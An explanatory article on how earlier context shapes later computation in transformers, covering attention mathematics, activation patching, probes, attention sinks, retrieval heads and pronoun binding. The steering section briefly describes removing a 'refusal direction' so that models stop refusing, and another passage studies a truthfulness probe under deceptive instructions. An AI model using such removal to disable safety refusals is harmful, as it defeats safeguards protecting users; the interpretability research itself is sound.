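# How earlier context changes later computation inside transformers

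## What does it mean for earlier text to change later computation?

A transformer is the type of neural network used for the language models in chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models read a text and predict what comes next. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that define its calculations, and the weights stay fixed while the model runs. But the text the model has already read affects which of its parts contribute to processing each new word, how much they contribute, and what information they work on. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations relate to its behaviour.

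### How a transformer runs

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and extend it. The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that vector step by step. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream.

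A layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from other positions into the current one. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream and leave the earlier contents in the sum. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

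$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have written to it. (The formula leaves out normalisation steps, which rescale the vector.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel. One layer writes information into it, and the information stays there for any later layer to pick up unless some layer in between deletes it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

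The computation at each position uses only information from that position and earlier ones, so adding words at the end of a text doesn't change any earlier vector. "Context" means all the tokens before the position the model is computing. "Activations" are the numbers the model computes during a run, and they vary from text to text while the weights stay the same.

An MLP works on one position at a time, so context can reach it only through attention. At the word "bank", for instance, an attention head may already have added information from an earlier "river" to the vector there. The MLP applies the same matrices either way, but it contains a nonlinear step, so the added information can switch a neuron on or off. Some models use a mixture of experts, in which the vector at each position also determines which of several MLPs run.

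### Where a head reads and what it writes

An attention head uses fixed matrices to compute three kinds of vector from the residual stream $x$. At the current position $t$ it forms a query, $q_t = W_Q x_t$. At each position $j$ up to and including $t$ it forms a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The weight that the head places on position $j$ is

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})},$$

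where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This function, the softmax, turns a set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds the following to the stream at position $t$:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, W_O v_j.$$

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these two formulas describe separable operations. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it writes based on what it reads.

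Suppose the text is "The cup is red and the plate is blue. The colour of the cup is", and an attention head at the final "is" gives "red" a score of 2 and "blue" a score of 0. If we ignore every other word, then since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are $7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$ for "red" and $1/8.39 \approx 0.12$ for "blue". The head's output at "is" is therefore a mixture that comes mostly from the earlier word "red".

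If the second sentence says "plate" instead of "cup", the final token is still "is", but an earlier head copies "plate" into its residual stream instead of "cup", so the same matrix $W_Q$ produces a different query. In this example, the keys are (2, 0) for "red" and (0, 2) for "blue", and we ignore the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$. The old query (1, 0) gave scores of 2 and 0. The new query (0, 1) gives 0 and 2, so the attention weights swap and the later head copies "blue", although no weight matrix has changed.

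The keys also depend on context. The key for "red" matches a query about the cup only because an earlier layer recorded which object the colour belongs to. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for an earlier head to affect a later one: by changing its queries, its keys or its values. Changes to queries and keys alter the attention pattern, while changes to values alter the information the head moves without affecting the pattern.

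The separation causes a known error in models with a single layer. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The current word ("in" or "at") affects only how much the head reads from "keep". The content it writes depends on "keep" alone, so the head promotes both "mind" and "bay" after either word.

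### Four kinds of change

Context can make a difference to later computation in four ways:

- It can change which components act: one set of heads may carry the signal when a statement is true and another set when it is false.
- It can change how strongly they act: if context halved the query in the cup example, the scores would be 1 and 0, and the weight on "red" would fall from 0.88 to 0.73.
- It can change what signals they receive: with "plate" in place of "cup", the same head concentrates just as sharply as before but passes on "blue".
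- It can change what a direction in activation space stands for: a direction that separates true from false statements in ordinary text might, after an instruction to lie, separate the statements that the model will affirm from those it will deny.

These changes often cause one another. For example, a changed signal can change which components act. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answers whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. One group of heads carried information from the word "banana" in the yellow case, and a different group did so in the red case. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of those heads, attention fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No".

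Changing the text always changes some activations, so finding different activations in two contexts shows very little. A calculator holds different numbers when it adds 2 and 3 than when it adds 40 and 50, but it follows the same procedure both times. The question is whether context does more than supply different data to the same procedure.

The answer depends on the level of description, and at both extremes it is trivial. At the lowest level the procedure never changes, because the same matrices multiply whatever vectors arrive. At the opposite extreme, every context can count as a new model. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a context on a transformer block is equivalent to a small edit of its MLP weights. In the simplest case, let $a$ be the attention output without the context and $a + \delta$ the output with it. Add to the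 MLP's first weight matrix $W$ the matrix

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

Then $(W + \Delta W)a = W(a + \delta)$, so the edited block produces exactly the same output without the context as the original did with it. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to deep models with current architectures in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. When they tested it on Google's Gemma 3 at high numerical precision, the edited model produced the same tokens without a prompt as the original did with one.

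That result does not show that a model changes its own weights as it processes text. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the hardware never performs it, and Goldwaser and colleagues had to compute a new edit for every token. Such an edit exists for almost any context, even one with a mundane effect, so its existence doesn't show whether the context reorganised the computation.

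A more useful distinction lies between the extremes. As a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run a model once, record its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In their simplest attention-only model, the output scores then become a linear function of the tokens, so the text supplies the information that attention moves but no longer affects where it goes. In the cup example, the head would keep copying "red" even if the question were about the plate. The frozen model goes wrong where the computation depends on the text changing the attention patterns.

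Whether rerouting counts as a new procedure is still partly a matter of definition, since a program that branches on its input remains one program. Experimenters therefore ask narrower questions, such as whether two contexts use the same circuit. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. Researchers can test whether the two contexts rely on the same heads and connections, but they must also choose how much overlap makes two circuits "the same".

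### Intervening on components

Ablation removes a component's output, often by setting it to zero, and measures how performance changes. A large loss shows that the behaviour depended on that component for the texts tested. It does not show what the component contributed, because one activation carries many kinds of information. If later layers never normally receive a zero there, some of the loss also comes from the unusual input. Replacing the output with its average over many texts reduces this problem.

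A small loss under ablation is ambiguous too, because an important head can look minor simply because other heads compensate for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over its function. In one study it cites, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost contribution.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the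 model holds that information. The choice of prompts determines which information the experiment locates. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead show where the model represents the language of the text.

The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether they are necessary for it. Suppose a component C works only when A and B both supply the right input. Restoring A alone doesn't restore C, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either input is enough, restoring A alone restores C, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss components like A and B.

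Patching finds the components that carry the difference between two prompts, but it misses components that do the same work on both. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it picks out the parts that handle the person and misses whatever establishes that the answer is a country. A study built on such pairs can make the computation look more dependent on context than it is. The details of the method also affect the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that different ways of corrupting a prompt and measuring the effect could lead to different interpretations.

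An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Path patching restricts the effect to one chosen route, so that a change in head A reaches only head B. An experimenter can then tell whether A influences the output directly or by changing what B reads, which ordinary patching may not distinguish. This makes path patching the natural way to test whether an earlier word affects the output by changing a later head's query. Like ordinary patching, it supports conclusions only about the kinds of prompt in the experiment.

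### Reading a property and proving its use

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property of a text from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, fit the classifier, and test it on new texts. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a form the classifier can read, but not that the model uses it.

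Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, demonstrated the gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses, in a setting where the right answer is known. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, yet removing the directions that encoded depth barely affected performance. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. Further tests suggested that the depth and distance directions play some part in computing where attention goes. The accuracy of the probes did not indicate how much more blocking the link would reduce performance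 than removing the depth directions.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects influenced the model's answer even though a probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from the activations at the objects, but they had no influence on the answer.

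Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for properties that nobody has specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation $z$ as a sum $\sum_i f_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ come from a large dictionary of directions and only a few of the strengths $f_i$ are nonzero. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature, meaning that it may represent some property of the text, and label it by looking at the passages that activate it. The dictionary is the same for every text, so a label based on one set of passages applies in a new context only if the direction still represents the same property there.

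Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used such a dictionary in *Decodability is Not Causality* to analyse a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was told to answer deceptively. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False output was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The overlap was far larger than chance would give, so the probe had picked up something relevant, but it was a poor guide to which features the output depended on.

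The dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn also need checking. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random directions or activation patterns scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. A readable label is weak evidence of what a feature does until an intervention on the feature has the effect the label predicts.

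Steering is one such intervention. Researchers add a vector $u$ to the residual stream, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha u$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observe how the model's behaviour changes. The vector may come from a probe, from the difference between average activations on two sets of texts, or from the outputs of particular heads, as with the function vectors that make a model perform a task. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives refusal as an example. Subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones yields a direction, and models stop refusing when researchers remove that direction from every component's output.

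Success of this kind shows that the direction can control the behaviour, but the model may not normally rely on that direction alone. Barez and colleagues caution that refusal may also be represented elsewhere in the network, and that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another.

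## What makes an attention head work on one text and idle on another?

An attention head's softmax weights always add up to one, so it must attend to something even when copying from earlier tokens would make the next prediction worse. In trained models, the head can then put its weight on an attention sink, a token that many positions attend to heavily although its meaning matters little to them. The sink is usually the first token, often a special marker that the software puts at the start of every text, and its value vector is close to zero. A head that places nearly all its weight there adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

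### How a sink turns a head down

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, an attention sink that scores 5 and a content token that scores 1. Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the content token gets $2.7/151.1$, or about 2 per cent of the weight. If earlier text changes the query or the key so that the content token scores 7, then $e^7 \approx 1096.6$ and its share rises to about 88 per cent. The content token's value vector is the same in both cases, but it contributes almost fifty times as much to the head's output.

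*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives the general form. Let the sink sit at position 0 with a value vector of zero, and let $s_{t,j}$ be the score of position $j$. The head's output is then

$$o_t = (1 - a_{t,0}) \sum_{j \ge 1} \tilde a_{t,j}\, W_O v_j,$$

where the weights $\tilde a_{t,j}$ are the attention weights on the other tokens, rescaled to add up to one. The factor in front works like a volume control:

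$$1 - a_{t,0} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j \ge 1} e^{s_{t,j}} - s_{t,0}\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

In the example, the factor in front is $\sigma(1-5) \approx 0.02$ and then $\sigma(7-5) \approx 0.88$. Context can therefore change this factor, which sets how strongly the head acts, separately from the weights inside the sum, which determine what it passes on.

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) recorded all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, on passages from four novels. About 60 per cent of the attention fell on sinks, which he defined to include newlines and the first 64 positions of each passage. But few heads shut down completely for long, and most are turned down to varying degrees. The median head put at least 90 per cent of its weight on sinks at only 3.8 per cent of positions, while the most idle quarter of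 heads did so at 22.6 per cent or more.

### Active and dormant heads

Earlier researchers had conjectured that models put unneeded attention on sinks. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) built on this idea in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, arguing that the same head is active on some inputs and dormant on others. They first showed this in a transformer with one layer, one attention head and one MLP, which is small enough to understand fully.

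This model was trained on an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. Normally, the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. Three characters ("t", "e" and the space) act as triggers. After a trigger, the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "at" is followed by "a". The MLP alone can predict what follows an ordinary character, but copying requires attention.

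In the trained model, the head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start marker everywhere else. Guo and colleagues zeroed the head and the MLP in turn and measured the loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the actual next token. Without the head, the model did worse than random guessing at copying, but its predictions after ordinary characters did not get worse. Without the MLP, those predictions became nearly random, while copying stayed well above chance.

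Their analysis also explains how a sink forms. At ordinary characters the MLP already predicts well, and anything the head copies makes the prediction worse. Training therefore shifts attention towards the token that worsens the prediction least. Heavy attention on that token pushes its value vector towards a small constant, which makes it a better sink. When they replaced the softmax with a function that allows all the weights to be zero, the model learned the task and no sink appeared.

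Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2-7B, a pretrained language model. One head in its middle layers spread its attention over the text when the input was GitHub code, but put it on the first token when the input was Wikipedia prose. Zeroing the head raised the loss substantially on code and hardly at all on Wikipedia. They reported that many other heads also switch with the context, and chose this one because its condition was easy to state. A head in Gemma 7B has a narrower condition. It responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

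*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) cites the apostrophe head as a natural example of a task where a model must act at a trigger and do nothing elsewhere. It proves that a single-layer softmax model can bring its error on such a task close to zero only by placing nearly all its attention on a fixed sink at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, it proves only that at least one layer must do this in at least one of those positions.

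### Is a low-output head really unused?

If dormant heads contribute nothing, removing all of them at once should do no damage. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They compared 12 ways of scoring how inactive a head is, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. For each question, they scored every head, zeroed those past a threshold and recorded the model's answer, so the removed heads could differ from one question to the next.

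The best score for each model identified an average of 12.2 per cent of heads that could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. Attention to the first token identified only 4.6 per cent. The most reliable sign of inactivity was an output vector that was short compared with those of other heads in the same layer. The advantage over first-token attention was largest in the OLMo-2 family. In one of those models, scoring heads by relative output length identified 19.5 per cent that could be zeroed, compared with 1.5 per cent for first-token attention.

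An attention pattern alone does not show whether a head is working. A head with no visible sink can still produce little output if it spreads its weight over several tokens whose value vectors are all small. A head can also attend almost entirely to a sink and still produce substantial output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) separates these sinks by function. One kind conditionally suppresses the head's output, which the paper calls an "adaptive NOP" after the processor instruction that does nothing. The other kind broadcasts a value vector of ordinary length, so every position that attends to the sink receives the same sizeable update.

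They prove a bound that shows why suppression needs a small value vector. If a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight on a sink, its output has length at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}.$$

If a head puts 95 per cent of its attention weight on the sink and its output is zero, the sink's value vector is at most about 5 per cent as long as the longest value vector.

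Fesser and colleagues tested the distinction by intervention, but in image transformers, where each position can also attend to later ones. Zeroing the value vector of a suppression sink barely changed the model's final representations, while giving it an ordinary value vector disrupted them. Zeroing a broadcasting sink's value also disrupted them. Swapping in the sink's value from a different image had a much smaller effect, so the broadcast seems to carry a fairly constant adjustment with little information about the particular image. When the team trained a model with gates that could scale each head's output directly, suppression sinks disappeared, as expected if their function is to turn heads down, but broadcasting sinks became far more common.

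A low output is thus better evidence of idleness than a sink pattern, but it shows only that one head was dispensable on one input. The head that Guo and colleagues could remove on Wikipedia text was important on code. Multiple-choice scores can also understate what removed heads contribute, because the model's probabilities can shift without changing which option ranks first, and backup heads may compensate for the removed ones. The exam experiment did not establish how much of the idleness depends on context. In the OLMo-2 model that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues examined layer by layer, the share of low-output heads in each layer was similar across three question-answering benchmarks, but these could have been the same heads each time or different heads in the same layers.

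The suppression matters even where the head's output does not. At the two layers where Oskin tried it, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens hurt the model more than deleting the head. With its attention spread this way, the head copied irrelevant material into the stream. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes the sink token from the heads that attend to it. Many of those heads may be redundant, but removing the start marker can substantially degrade a model that learned to rely on it.

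### Measuring a head against its own average

Output length measures how much a head writes, but a head can write a lot and do much the same thing on every text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures how far a head departs from its usual behaviour. Its baseline uses only token types, which are entries in the model's vocabulary, so every occurrence of "red" has the same type whatever surrounds it.

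For a given head, they run the model over a large body of text and record two kinds of average. $W_{st}$ is the average attention that a current token of type $s$ pays to type $t$ when $t$ is present, and $\mu_t$ is the average vector that the head copies from tokens of type $t$. For a new text $X$ in which no type repeats, the predicted attention and output are

$$\hat a_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}, \qquad \hat z = \sum_{t \in X} \hat a_{st}\,\mu_t.$$

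The researchers call this prediction a mean field, a term from physics for replacing detailed interactions with their average. The prediction depends on which types the text contains, not on their order. In "The cup is red and the plate is blue. The colour of the cup is", swapping "red" and "blue" would leave the prediction unchanged. The behaviour of a head that retrieves the right colour must therefore differ from the prediction.

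The departure, or mean-field deviation, is $1 - \cos(z, \hat z)$, where $z$ is the head's real output. It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. It can arise because the head attends to unusual places, or because the tokens it attends to carry information they picked up from this particular text.

Adler and colleagues ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers have studied in detail. The twenty heads with the largest deviations included:

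- five "position movers", which carry information about where a token stands in the text
- three induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token
- five name movers, which earlier work had found copying names in sentences about who gave something to whom
- four "content movers", a tentative label for heads that carry material such as the document's topic

The remaining three could not be confidently explained. Three of the position movers attend to the start marker, so they would look dormant from their attention patterns alone, yet they rank first, third and fifth. The ranking does not prove that they contribute much, because the cosine compares only direction, not length.

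Previous-token heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one, and duplicate-token heads, which attend to tokens identical to the current one, ranked lowest. Duplicate-token heads ranked low because the current token's type already determines which tokens they attend to. Previous-token heads ranked low because Adler and colleagues averaged each head's output over all contexts with the same current type before comparing it with the prediction. On any single text, the prediction for a previous-token head is poor, since the head attends to one position and the prediction spreads its weight over many. These errors cancel across many texts, because the head's average output at "York" reflects which words tend to come before "York".

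A head with a low rank can therefore still be active and sensitive to the text. A previous-token head copies different information from each text, but always by the same rule, and later heads need its output to perform induction. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that, in general, early heads apply one rule at every position and leave labels that later heads use to find what the current context requires. They base this on a few circuits in one small model.

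Another test measured how much a model's loss changes when the average replaces the real computation. In GPT-2, the loss rose by 9.2 on strings of random tokens that contained a repeated passage and by 2.4 on ordinary web text. It fell slightly on random strings without a repetition. The deviation itself was a less precise measure. It averaged 0.46 on the repeated strings but 0.29 on both web text and plain random strings, because random sequences also produce unusual attention. A large deviation shows that a head is doing something its average does not predict, but not whether this helps the model.

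The same substitution works almost perfectly on models early in training. Adler and colleagues applied it to saved training stages of Pythia, a family of open models, for the thousand most frequent token types. Up to about step 100, the substitution did not worsen predictions, although the models were already improving fast. It began to worsen them soon afterwards, at about the same step in models of 160 million and 12 billion parameters. This means that the models gained almost nothing from the arrangement of the preceding words at first, and their heads developed specific responses to context later.

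### Heads that read the text and heads that recall training

A model can answer a question from a passage in the prompt or from what it learned in training. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, asked whether models use different heads for these two kinds of answer. They studied versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Their method relies on a contrast. In the open-book condition, the model sees a passage altered to support a false answer, for example that Mike Tyson worked as a firefighter. If it answers "firefighter", the information must have come from the passage. In the closed-book condition there is no passage, and the researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly from memory. They then applied a technique called AttnLRP, which starts from the score of the answer and passes shares of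 it backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the components that produced it. Let $R_h(y)$ be the total positive share that head $h$ receives for answer $y$. Each head's score is

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{false}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{true}})\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over questions. The 100 heads with the highest scores are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads, named after the parameters that store what a model has learned.

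Removing heads confirmed that both groups matter. Deleting 20 of Llama 3.1's 1,024 heads, all from the relevant group, reduced performance by 14 to 64 per cent, depending on the condition, while deleting random heads had little effect. The groups also generalised to a second set of questions that had not been used to choose them.

Without the parametric heads, the model still answered well from a passage, and slightly better when the passage contradicted what it had learned in training. But without the in-context heads, it also got worse at answering from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues attribute this to in-context heads that process the question, which the model needs whether it answers from the passage or from memory. They therefore divided the in-context heads into task heads, whose contribution comes from the words of the question, and retrieval heads, whose contribution comes from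 the answer in the passage.

Three interventions tested these roles on short biographies, and the table gives the percentage of the expected answers that appeared in Llama 3.1's output.

| Intervention | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Insert task-head outputs from a question into a biography with no question | 94.8 | 18.0 |
| Insert parametric-head outputs about one person into a question about another | 38.8 | 6.7 |
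| Raise retrieval heads' attention to a phrase hidden in the text | 93.5 | 15.9 |

The first and third results are strong evidence for the proposed roles. The second is weaker because the parametric heads carried some knowledge about the person, but usually not enough to produce the expected fact. The MLPs, which the study left out, may hold much of the rest.

The scores also form a continuum with the two groups at its extremes, and Kahardipraja and colleagues note that some heads in the middle specialise in neither role. The task heads found for question answering did not work for translation, where the same method picked out a different set of 15. The labels describe what a head mostly contributes on a certain kind of prompt.

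Even so, the retrieval heads can be used to trace where an answer came from. A linear probe on their outputs distinguished answers taken from the passage from answers recalled from training. Given one answer of each kind, it ranked the pair correctly at least 94 per cent of the time. Combined with the heads' attention, the probe also located the source word in 84 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

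### Retrieval heads in long contexts

Researchers first identified retrieval heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hide a short answer in a long irrelevant text and ask the model for it. In *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a head counts as a retrieval head if it copies tokens from the hidden answer often enough while the model produces them. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that this score favours word-for-word copying and can miss heads that find a paraphrase or a relevant premise. Kahardipraja and colleagues also found this score less effective at locating the heads that matter. Removing 20 of their in-context heads did about as much damage as removing 100 heads chosen by a copying score.

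The active retrieval heads can change during a single answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) therefore identifies them again each time the model retrieves information, and uses their attention to select which parts of the prompt remain visible.

Retrieval depends more on shared words when the passage is far from the question. Oskin found that when a question described the hidden item without sharing a word with it, the models retrieved the item 95 per cent of the time if it was close to the question. At distances of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate fell to between 0 and 16 per cent in every model he measured. A distant passage is much more likely to activate these heads if it shares a word with the question.

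A head may also find the right passage and still transmit too little of it. If the relevant token scores 5 and 1,000 others score 0, the relevant token receives $148.4/1148.4$, or about 13 per cent of the attention. With 10,000 others, it still ranks first but receives only about 1.5 per cent. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of dilution in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model had to follow a path through a long list of links, choosing the next link at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy per step fell from nearly perfect to about 20 per cent. The retrieval heads, 1 to 2 per cent of all heads, still ranked the correct link among their top 5 per cent at most steps, but the amount of attention they gave it dropped sharply.

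Ye and colleagues then used the retrieval heads' rankings to select tokens, and raised the attention scores of those tokens in every head. This improved results on two demanding long-context benchmarks by up to 25 per cent relative to the unmodified method. Part of the model's failure on long texts therefore came from heads that had located the right material but passed on too weak a signal.

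## How do pronouns already in a text affect the choice of later ones?

Retrieval is harder when several earlier words could fill the same gap. Suppose a text begins "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day." A sentence about a customer follows, with the pronoun "she". The model must then fill the blank in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." The right answer is "they", because the text has already used that pronoun for the technician. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, compared three mechanisms that would each give a different answer:

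- Entity binding gives "they". The model links the technician to a pronoun in the first sentence and retrieves the link at the blank.
- Recency gives "she". The model repeats the latest pronoun.
- Stereotype gives "he". The model uses the pronoun that it learned to associate with technicians in training.

Language models choose the wrong pronoun more often when a text also mentions another person. Llama-3.1-70B chose the right pronoun in 90 per cent of texts about one person, but in only 49 per cent when a sentence about someone else interrupted the text. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 93 to 82 per cent. People make almost no errors on this task.

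The stereotype differs between models. Trinley and colleagues measured it by giving each model only the final sentence. For the technician, most of the ten models preferred "he", but Llama-3.1-70B preferred "they" and OLMo-2-7B preferred "she". OLMo-2-1B preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse and secretary, so its "stereotype" is a general preference for "he".

### Swapping part of a vector

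The vector at the blank may carry all three signals at once. Activation patching copies the whole vector, so it can't separate them. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for a part of the vector that carries just one signal. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on two texts, a base and a source, and take the residual stream vector at the same layer and position in each.
2. Rotate both vectors. This describes them along new axes without changing their lengths or the angle between them.
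3. Replace the base vector's values on some of the new axes with the source's values, rotate the result back, and let the run on the base text continue.
4. Compare the output with the pronoun that the hypothesis predicts. Adjust the rotation so that the two match more often, leaving the model's own weights fixed, and repeat.

If $R$ is the rotation and $m$ is a list with 1 for each swapped axis and 0 for the others, the new vector is

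$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry.

The rotation matters because a signal may be spread over many entries of the vector. Suppose the base vector is (3, 1), the source vector is (1, 5), and the sum of a vector's two entries carries the pronoun while their difference carries something else. Copying only the pronoun from the source to the base requires a vector with the source's sum, 6, and the base's difference, 2. That vector is (4, 2), which swapping single entries cannot produce.

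Trinley and colleagues used a version of DAS that also learns how many axes to swap. They scored it by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of text pairs where the output after the swap matches the prediction. With three possible pronouns, random guessing would score about 0.33.

As with steering, a high score shows that the swapped directions can control the answer, but the model may not normally rely on them alone. Middling scores are harder to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to compute "(A and B) or C" and used DAS to look for its final answer. One location scored 0.78, although it seemed to track only C. The answer equals C whenever A and B are not both true, so the hypothesis that this location held the final answer looked right on those inputs and failed on the rest.

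### Three signals for one pronoun

When two mechanisms predict the same pronoun, both appear to succeed if the model produces it. To tell the mechanisms apart, Trinley and colleagues built three sets of 14,400 text pairs. In each set, two mechanisms agree on the source's pronoun and the third predicts a different one. In the set for binding, for example, the technician's stated pronoun is "she", while recency and stereotype both predict "he". If the model answers "she" after the swap, the swapped directions carried the binding.

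The table gives each mechanism's score on the set meant to isolate it.

| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Most of these scores are well above chance, and no mechanism scores highest in every model. But the sets do not isolate the mechanisms cleanly. On the stereotype set in Gemma-2-9B, directions trained for recency scored 1.00, while those trained for stereotype scored 0.60. One reason may be that the source texts in the printed examples leave out the customer. This makes the latest pronoun the technician's own, but the labels in two of the sets use a different pronoun for recency.

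A stricter test froze each learned rotation and applied it to all three sets. The recency rotation behaved differently from the other two. In Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.90 on the recency set, where the others scored below 0.40. The binding and stereotype rotations tended to score similarly to each other on each set. In OLMo-2-13B, both scored 0.54 on the recency set, and they scored 0.56 and 0.61 respectively on the binding set and 0.80 and 0.82 on the stereotype set. The binding rotation did not score highest on the binding set in any of the six models. These results are good evidence for a separate recency signal, but not for separate binding and stereotype signals.

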